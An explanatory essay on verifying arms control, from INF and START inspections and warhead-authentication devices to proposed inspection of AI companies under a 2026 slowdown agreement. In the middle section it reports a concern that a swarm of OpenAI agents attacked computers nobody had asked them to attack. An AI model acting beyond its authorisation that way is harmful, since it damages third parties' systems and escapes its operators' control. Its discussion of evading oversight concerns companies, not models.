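In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Pifer (2018), a former American diplomat, writes that the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 missiles by the summer of 1991.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) explained that finding even one banned missile after 1 July 1991 would show a violation. It added that under START, the strategic arms treaty then being negotiated, inspectors would have to count weapons against limits.

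Suppose a country hides 20 banned missiles, and satellites have a 5% chance of photographing each one. The chance of photographing at least one is 64%, and one clear photograph would prove a violation. If the treaty instead allowed 600 missiles and the country kept 620, the same photograph would prove nothing, because the missile in it could be one of the legal 600. The other side would have to count more than 600 missiles, some of them mobile, without counting any twice. START's negotiators considered tagging legal weapons as they left the factory. Any untagged missile would then be illegal, so a limit on tagged missiles would be nearly as easy to check as a ban.

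The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) makes the same point about bans, but notes that they restrict countries more than ceilings do. A ban is easy to check only if inspectors can tell a banned weapon from a permitted one.

### X-raying railcars at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, the missiles' first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

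Up to 30 American inspectors could live outside the plant and watch its gates day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go in. They measured railcars leaving the plant. If a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could scan it with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a beam powerful enough to penetrate the missile's canister, and the image showed the missile's length and diameter.

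The machine could have revealed much more than that, including the composition of the rocket's fuel. The treaty therefore allowed the inspectors to view only a "slice" of the missile, and Soviet officials demanded extensive test results before they would let the Americans use it. American officials privately called these demands reasonable. CargoScan cost between $6 million and $14 million, and it was not ready when the inspections began in July 1988.

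The inspectors also had a much simpler check. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile at random, have the end of its canister opened and look inside. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and five of them were disguised SS-20s. With eight openings, the inspectors would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one, and because SS-20s were banned, a single one would have proved a violation. CargoScan was the stronger control because the inspectors could use it on every missile.

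It was also the instrument that caused a crisis. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's storage of images on magnetic tape and to its operating and safety procedures. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it sat under constant American observation until 9 March, when plant officials announced they were taking it away. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister, and they did. Two more missiles left that day after inspectors had measured the railcars by hand. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant agreeing on changes, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls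 the episode a rare low point in the treaty's operation.

Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah, where the Soviet Union had matching inspection rights, measured vehicles with a long pole painted in black and white stripes. The Americans at Votkinsk used an infrared scanner connected to a computer. The Los Angeles Times reported that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill". A pole works just as well for deciding whether a truck is too small to hold a missile, and anybody watching can see the result. But inspectors could not have used it to tell which missile was inside a canister.

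The treaty's last dispute was over a missile's range, which inspectors could not measure with either. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. A missile's range depends on its fuel, engine and weight, so a photograph cannot establish it, and the inspectors' rights at the factory gates had expired in 2001. Pifer suggested that Russia could exhibit the missile and explain its characteristics, but the two sides never resolved the dispute. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*.

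### What START counted

START I, signed in 1991, set rules for what counted as a missile. According to the treaty's text, reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a missile's first stage counted as a whole missile if the country stored its missiles in stages, so an inspector who found a first stage did not have to prove that the other stages existed. A missile in its launch canister also counted as one missile. The equipment that American teams could bring was also simple. The list in the State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* begins with five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones for each team.

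START I also gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it carried. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, counted the warheads mounted on each deployed missile. Inspectors picked a missile and counted the objects on its front end. The host could cover these objects to hide their shape. If the host said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check. This gave away no secrets, because an object that really was non-nuclear had no nuclear design to reveal.

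Under New START, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Crews do not normally keep bombers loaded in peacetime, so a count of mounted weapons would usually have been zero. Counting the weapons available for the bombers would have required letting inspectors into the storage bunkers. Negotiators could tolerate an undercount partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

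New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy 1,550 warheads each, but in 2019 each had more than 6,000 in total, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. The treaty did not limit or count short-range weapons, retired warheads or those in storage (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). An overseer could therefore be almost certain that a country was obeying the treaty and still have only a rough idea of how many nuclear weapons it had.

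*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements on features such as the number of inspection methods and how much access inspectors had. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest. The researchers chose the weights, and the score measures how intensive the checking was meant to be, not how much cheating it would have caught. They attribute the high scores to the balance between the two superpowers, which had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of each other.

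All three treaties have now ended. START I expired in December 2009 and New START in February 2026. New START's inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Adequate verification and near certainty

In the 1970s, American officials aimed for *adequate* verification. They wanted to catch any cheating large enough to matter militarily, early enough to respond, but did not expect to catch every violation.

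Suppose a country secretly adds five warheads a month. Its rival thinks 200 extra warheads would matter, and would need a year to respond to them. The country will reach 200 after 40 months, so the rival has to discover the cheating within 28 months to have a year left. If its inspectors and satellites have an 8% chance of discovering the cheating in any one month, they have a 90% chance of doing so in time. That may well be adequate, even though there is a 92% chance that they will miss the cheating in the first month.

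According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection. But the difference was smaller than it sounded, since Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that effective verification too meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

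Some critics wanted verification to be closer to certain, and a total ban encourages this demand because every stray missile is a violation. In the INF Treaty's first year, each side accused the other of about half a dozen minor breaches. Most involved a training missile or launcher that its owner had apparently lost track of, and none was militarily important. Even an obvious violation may not matter much. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that its large radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty limiting missile defences, but the radar would have been of little use for shooting down American missiles.

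An overseer who demands near certainty may also choose the wrong checks. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that politicians had oversold on-site inspection because years of claims about Soviet cheating had persuaded the public that only on-site inspection was enough. Inspection and satellites worked best together, since inspectors at Votkinsk could not have seen a secret factory elsewhere and satellites could not have seen inside a canister. Six times in the treaty's first year, the Soviet Union wheeled out all the SS-25s at bases that the United States had named and left them in the open for 12 hours while American satellites photographed them.

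How much cheating is significant also depends on how many weapons a country is supposed to have. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly matter to a rival with 6,000 but would matter a great deal to one that had cut its arsenal to 100. Deeper cuts would therefore require better checks, probably including checks on the warheads themselves.

### Certification and authentication

Before a country dismantles a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the sealed container is a real warhead. Otherwise the country could dismantle a fake and keep the weapon. All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, and a detector can sort the gamma rays from this material by energy. The resulting *spectrum* depends on which materials are inside, how much of each there is and how they are arranged, all of which nuclear states keep secret. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication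 Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than 50 years.

An information barrier, which shows only pass or fail, is meant to solve this, but each side needs its own assurance about the device:

- *Certification* is the process by which the host, who owns the warhead, becomes confident that the device is safe to use near it and leaks no secrets.
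- *Authentication* is the process by which the inspector becomes confident that the device is reporting a real measurement.

These needs conflict. The host wants to examine the device in private, but *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that private access gives the host a prime opportunity to tamper with it. The inspector wants to take the device apart after the measurement, when its memory may still hold the warhead's secrets.

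In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light to confirm that some weapon components were real. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, recalls that one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) know of one American information barrier that officials certified for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, who had no way to authenticate the barrier.

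Modern electronics make both tasks harder. Kowitt and colleagues explain that an information barrier may contain chips with millions of components, each about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. The host could hide a circuit that turns the light green on a secret signal, and the inspector could hide one that stores the spectrum. Publishing the software does not help if nobody can confirm that the chip does only what the software specifies.

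*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed radiation-measurement devices going back to the late 1980s. Most of the developers wanted a simple design, but few achieved one. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that people keep adding features until nobody fully understands the device. After 30 years of research, no device had satisfied both sides at once.

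### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser built a prototype information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, before anybody had thought of such devices. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip's circuits, drawn a complete diagram and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think it implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s hid a flaw in the chip that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and that nobody has found the flaw since. Designers of network taps for AI data centres have since borrowed the idea of using electronics simple enough to inspect.

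The prototype compares each object with a *template*, a record of the spectrum of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An inspector might choose this reference warhead at random from those on deployed missiles. Checking another warhead then takes five steps:

1. A standard radiation detector picks up gamma rays from the object, and a circuit board converts each one into a number for its energy.
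2. The Apple IIe sorts them into 256 narrow energy channels and stops after 262,144 gamma rays. At a typical rate this takes two to three minutes.
3. The program corrects the energy scale using thorium in welding rods wrapped around the detector, which gives off gamma rays of a known energy.
4. It merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template's.
5. If the difference is below an agreed threshold, the object passes.

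The comparison is a *chi-squared test*, a standard way to measure how far a set of counts differs from what was expected:

χ² = (M₁ − T₁)²/T₁ + (M₂ − T₂)²/T₂ + … + (M₁₂ − T₁₂)²/T₁₂

Here M is the measured count in each bin and T is the template's count. Suppose the template has 10,000 gamma rays in one bin. Radioactive decay is random, so a genuine warhead will typically give a count about 100 higher or lower, which adds about 1 to the total. A count 5% too high adds 25. With 12 bins, a genuine warhead should score about 11 on average, and a fake should score much higher.

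The whole program is about 4,000 bytes long, roughly two pages of plain text, and needs less than 1,500 bytes of memory for its data. It is in machine language, so a legislator could not read it, but a small country without a weapons laboratory could find people able to check every instruction. The designs are public, and the device costs about $250.

Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype on small radioactive sources of the kind used in teaching laboratories. Cobalt-60 stood in for the genuine warhead. The fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added further from the detector. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups, so a threshold of 100 would have classified every measurement correctly. They built the template by averaging 150 measurements of the cobalt, apparently the same ones they then tested against it. That would have made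 the results look only slightly better, because each measurement has little influence on an average of 150.

The test was much easier than a real inspection. Nobody was trying to design a fake with a matching spectrum, and real warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture. The two sides would have to negotiate a threshold high enough to accept genuine warheads despite those differences, but low enough to reject fakes. Kütt and Glaser chose their threshold of 100 arbitrarily.

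Glaser and colleagues later applied the 12-bin comparison to 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball at an American nuclear facility. All 100 passed at a threshold of 30, which should reject about one genuine object in 1,000. Plutonium is a more realistic test material, but the measurements included no fakes.

Besides the 6502 chip, both sides also have to trust the Apple's memory, the detector, a ready-made power supply and the converter that turns electrical pulses into numbers. A company still makes the 6502, so somebody could put a new, altered chip into an old-looking case. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with high-resolution X-ray microscopes or proving their age, but they had not yet done either. Even an unaltered device can give a wrong answer if the host hides a radioactive source nearby to distort its energy scale.

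Glaser and colleagues propose storing the template on a punched card. The device would calculate a hash, or fingerprint, of the card's data and display it at every inspection. The host could also lay a mask with a few openings over the card, so inspectors could see some of the holes and confirm, for example, that a bin's count was below 8,192. A layperson could follow most of this by eye, but would still have to trust whatever calculated the hash.

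### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Glaser had earlier worked with Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Robert Goldston, a physicist, on a different solution, published as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held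 the same number, unless Alice rigged the one pair Bob didn't check. Bob learns almost nothing about how many marbles the bags held, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A machine fires neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each spot. Suppose each spot would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. The genuine warhead lets 300 through at one spot and 800 at another. Before the inspection, the host secretly *preloads* the detectors with 700 counts at the first spot and 200 at the second. If the inspected warhead matches, both spots finish at 1,000. The inspector could have predicted that total without measuring anything, so they learn nothing about the design from it. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through at the first spot, the total there is 1,200.

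A dishonest host could preload a detector to suit the fake. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the reference warhead and the other to the inspected object. If one set suits only the fake, each round has an even chance of a mismatch. If the test always reveals a mismatch, a cheating host would go undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time. A mismatch can also expose secrets, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

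Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their seven detectors used no electronics. Each held a gel-like material in which neutrons create visible bubbles, which the researchers counted in photographs. When the pattern matched the reference, the totals were level apart from random scatter. The researchers clearly detected the change when they swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less certain when they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, because a matching object would have produced a difference that large about 1% of the time. They tested the objects from only one angle, and the cubes contained no nuclear material.

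Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other instruments too, but they pointed out that the protocol shows only that objects are alike. If the inspector has no trusted reference warhead, the objects could all match because every container is empty. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), they wrote that the method moves the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere.

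They also found that secrets could leak by accident. If a warhead sits slightly out of line with the preloaded pattern, its edges show up in the result. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the preload itself and can work out the secret image from it. Mathematicians can repeat a zero-knowledge proof thousands of times to rule out luck, but each neutron measurement might take hours.

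| | Apple IIe barrier | Zero-knowledge protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Pass or fail | Counts that should be level everywhere |
| What the equipment holds | The template and the object's spectrum | The preload, but never a full image of the warhead |
| When a trusted reference warhead is needed | Once, to validate the template | At every inspection |
| What specialists have to check | The hardware and a short program | Calibration, alignment, the neutron dose and the statistics |

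The marble analogy makes the zero-knowledge idea easy to understand, perhaps easier than a chi-squared test. Confirming that real detectors behave like the buckets is harder. An inspector can count bubbles without training but needs a physicist to judge whether small differences are noise, and the host needs one to judge whether they reveal a secret. Checking the Apple IIe relies more on ordinary electronics and programming, which many more people understand.

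### What the old chip gave up

Vintage hardware did nearly as well as modern hardware in the test Glaser and Kütt ran, although they have said that it "comes at a price" in performance. The Apple IIe's spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern commercial system, because the detector crystal limited both.

The group's previous prototype is a better comparison. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes a device that used the same model of detector with a modern circuit board running Linux. Like the Apple IIe, it distinguished cobalt from cobalt with a little caesium. It took one minute, compared with two or three for the Apple IIe, partly because it recorded fewer gamma rays. It also kept 2,500 energy bins, while the Apple IIe reduces the data to 12, so a cheat designing a fake would have to match far fewer numbers to fool the Apple IIe. Neither test included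 such a fake, so nobody knows how much this weakens the check. But coarse data also contain less information that could leak, which the host would count as an advantage.

The loss would be greater under a treaty that required inspectors to measure the proportions of different kinds of plutonium, as one British-Norwegian prototype was designed to do. This measurement usually requires a more precise detector and takes hours, and the old chip might struggle with the extra data. If inspectors only need to check whether two objects match, the chip's limits matter less than whether the reference warhead is genuine.

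### Later devices and the lack of a customer

Kowitt and colleagues think the Apple IIe does not go far enough, because both sides still have to authenticate its stored software. Their 2026 device has no software and consists of about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, which correspond to particular energies, and displays the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full, sensitive signal.

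The researchers used it to compare highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead, with depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. They counted neutrons at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and divided by the count at an energy where it does not. The ratio was 0.37 for the enriched uranium and 0.48 for the depleted, a difference about six times the measurement error. They also placed a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam so that an inspector could not infer the object's contents from the counts.

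They suggest that the inspecting side could supply several copies of the device, and the host could take all but two apart. If the inspectors had rigged two of ten copies, the chance that both would survive would be one in 45. But a single rigged copy would survive one time in five, and one might be enough to leak a secret. The researchers have not worked out a full certification procedure or tested the device on plutonium or complicated shapes. To measure something different, both sides would have to agree to adjust the circuit by hand.

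By contrast, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes running a neural network on encrypted measurements. This could extract more information from the measurements while keeping them secret, but far fewer people could check it than could check 500 electrical parts.

More than 25 states belong to a partnership that studies how to verify disarmament, and several have taken part in field exercises. But Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. No treaty has adopted the Apple IIe, the zero-knowledge protocol or any of their successors. Now that New START has ended, no treaty limits the missiles that would carry the warheads either.

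## Inspecting AI companies under an agreement to slow down

No treaty limits the development of AI, but in the second half of 2026 people began working out how inspectors might check compliance with one. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

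In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. His plan would place outside evaluators in every leading company, then set common limits among companies in democracies, and finally seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

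In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about its compute and training is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

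Evaluators still need a rule to check companies against. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how it would work, and the proposals do differ widely in what an outsider would have to see to verify compliance.

### From switching chips off to judging risk

| Rule | What an outsider has to confirm | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the chips off | The building draws almost no power | Anybody who can read the meter, for buildings they know about |
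| Ban training above a set amount of compute | Too few chips ran for too few days, and no other site joined in | An inspector who can count, plus specialists to look for split training runs |
| Keep each new model out of research for a set time | What every machine is running, and for what purpose | Specialists who can see all of the company's compute |
| Cap the share of compute spent on research | The total amount of compute and the purpose of each job | Auditors and AI researchers |
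| Cap the risk itself | Whether a risk assessment is right | Specialists, who may disagree |

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the rules that are simplest to enforce. A government could first order companies to stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers. Later it could require at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another option would let companies use AI models in their research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier.

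Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the danger directly, for example to a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a comparable disaster, so that companies could go faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. But they accept that assessments of this danger are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could more easily abuse the rule. A company that disagreed with its assessors would also have no simple fact to point to.

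Switching everything off is the easiest option to verify, but customers lose their service. It may be the only option for countries that distrust each other and want to stop training immediately. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville), concludes that devices for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better devices allowed the data centres to reopen.

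### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers argues that detailed rules do not have to wait for new devices. Under *whole-lab inspection*, the United States and China would each put human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk round offices and data centres, question staff, and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

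Companies already keep most of these records, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, so inspectors might need little more than new accounts on existing systems. They could identify the jobs that use the most compute and ask what they are for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, stop agents from starting training runs, and restrict a model's later training to approved subjects such as medicine. AI Frontiers compares hiding a training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

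The inspectors would also see the companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers accepts this and points out that American and Soviet inspectors once counted each other's warheads by hand. But inspecting a whole AI lab is more like letting a rival read a weapons laboratory's files. The arms inspectors counted objects that the host could cover, and the Americans at Votkinsk were not allowed into the factory.

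### Would inspectors understand what they read?

An inspection can be hard for most people to understand even if it uses no new technology. Anybody can count ten objects on the front of a missile, but a legislator can't interpret a log entry that lists a program's name, a dataset and 96,000 hours of chip time. Even an engineer may have to ask several people whether the job was meant to make a model more capable. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts on advanced models who understand how a test can mislead.

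Such experts can learn a lot inside a company that cooperates. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI had automated and sped up research at Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) treats it as substantial evidence that AI far beyond human ability is less than two years away. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a company breaking an agreement would have reason to leave incriminating work out of its logs. Read-only access prevents inspectors from tampering with the records, but the company could still do so.

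Inspectors' best protection against cheating is the number of records and people a cheat would have to keep consistent. If 200 employees know about a forbidden project, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling an inspector, the chance that at least one tells within a year is 87%. If only ten employees know, it is under 10%. Whole-lab inspection should therefore work much better against a large training run than against a small team. AI agents that do the work of many researchers reduce the number of people who need to know.

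No human team could read all of a large company's records. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors search them with AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside. The company's own agents would be a poor choice because they could favor the company, as an auditor chosen by a factory could favor the factory. As with warhead detectors, the company would want proof that an outside agent carried no secrets away.

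### Are the secrets already easy to steal?

AI Frontiers argues that inspection would expose little beyond what a determined government could already obtain. Researchers change employers, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. Governments can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can break in through faulty network software or hardware that has been tampered with.

This is plausible for individual ideas, but theft takes time, risks exposure and may yield only fragments. An accredited inspector would have continuous access to everything, and might also learn where the company's defences are weak. The company with the better secrets would lose more, so to accept inspections, its government would have to value the slowdown more highly than the rival government did.

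If spying is so easy, each government can already find out much of what the other's companies are doing, which also weakens the case for inspectors. Inspectors would still be useful because a government can show their findings to its legislature or allies more easily than it can reveal what a spy stole.

### Would hidden projects show in chip records?

Inspectors inside known companies can't see an undeclared laboratory, which is the bypass problem again. AI Frontiers proposes that the leading chipmakers hand over records of what they made and sold. Auditors would compare these totals with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips. They would have few companies' records to check because few companies can make advanced chips.

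The records would have to be very accurate. If they show five million chips and inspectors can find 98% of them, the missing 100,000 might be broken, in transit or in a secret data centre. That is enough to fill six buildings like the one in the earlier Llama-sized example, which held 16,000 chips. To rule out even one such building, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chips. A treaty partner might tolerate a larger gap if a secret project using the missing chips could not catch up with the declared projects, but it would have to keep reconsidering this as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips.

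*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on a longer list of sources. Besides sales records and power use, it includes intelligence agencies, compulsory reporting, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. The longer list seems more realistic for chips sold before anybody planned to track them.

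A developer might also split a large job into pieces that each look harmless. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concluded that cloud providers could probably detect customers doing this. But a provider controlled by a government that is cheating on the agreement would have no reason to report it.

### A waiting period is easy to state

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible American legislation. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, Amodei wants to slow the use of AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait (the clause is quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic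 is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

Confirming that a company has obeyed this rule is much harder than understanding it. The overseer has to know when training ended, but developers often keep training a model after it is good enough to use. Somebody also has to decide whether the model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, and whether a given task counts as improving future models. For example, the rule allows a programmer to use the new model to fix a billing system, but not to speed up a training program.

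annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version with a clearer start. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, the company would file its hash with an auditor and then wait, at first for ten days and eventually for up to 90. The hash does not reveal the model, and the company cannot later swap in a different file or backdate the filing. A layperson could check the date and see whether two hashes match.

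This version also avoids the question of what the work is for by banning more of it, so even fixing the billing system would have to wait. Someone still has to judge which models are capable enough to fall under the rule. A filed hash proves that the company had a particular file on a particular day, but it doesn't prove that no unfiled model is running on another machine.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that an overseer cannot confirm that a company has delayed using a model internally without verified accounts of how the company uses its compute. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal work uses the restricted model, separate internal work from customers' work, make sure that research done on a publicly available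 model does not come back into the company, and account for all the compute. A rule that sets only dates therefore requires almost the same checks as a rule about compute.

Critics also doubt that the wait would achieve much. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Keeping the wait at 14 days throughout would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The two analyses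 use the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little evidence, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high.

Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks the trial gives Anthropic useful practice but wants a longer wait.

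### Accounts of how a company uses its compute

The AI Futures Project calls its proposed accounts *verified compute allocation disclosures*. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would produce them:

1. **Log each workload.** The company records every job its chips perform, including how long it took, which chips it used and who started it. For research jobs it keeps the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it notes which model and whether the results will feed into training.
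2. **Classify it.** AI systems and people sort the jobs into *capabilities* work, which helps to make models more capable, and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. **Weight the chips.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.
4. **Audit the result.** An outside auditor checks the records and looks for compute that is missing from them.
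5. **Publish the shares.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company reports the percentages, the conversion rates, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Weighting chip-hours by performance matters because chips differ so much. Suppose a company spends 10,000 chip-hours on research using new chips and 10,000 on customer work using old ones. Without weighting, research takes half of the compute. If a new chip does as much work per hour as two and a half old ones, research takes 71%.

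Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's accounts before and after a government limits its research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the limit, so capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog post that introduced the plan, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly building better successors) by about a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

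Lifland gives another reason to limit research compute as well as training runs. If a government delays only the runs, researchers keep finding better methods. The next approved run could then produce a sudden jump in ability, and a rival could steal the unused methods.

### How much could an overseer rely on the accounts?

A citizen could compare a published figure of 20% with a legal cap as easily as a bank's ratio with the legal minimum. But the figure would be more like a risk-weighted ratio than a leverage ratio, because it would depend on thousands of judgements the citizen never sees. The company would make the initial judgements, and German banks in a similar position estimated lower risks when doing so saved them money.

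Dean and Larsen expect companies to have strong reasons to cheat during a slowdown, so they do not think the basic version of their accounts could verify one. They estimate that extra measures could still hold the error to about 6%, but nobody has yet measured it at a company that was trying to mislead its auditors. If the error means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports spending 15% on capabilities could really be spending 21%. Auditors could still easily distinguish a company that spends 66% from one that spends 20%, but they could not tell whether a company that reports 15% is just under its cap or over it.

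A company could cheat mainly by leaving computing work out of its accounts or putting it in the wrong category. Auditors can look for missing work by comparing the reported total with purchase records, electricity bills and a count of the chips. A visitor to the site can help with some of this, for example by checking that a supposedly idle rack is switched off. Work done for customers is harder to audit, because some contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts of what its models did.

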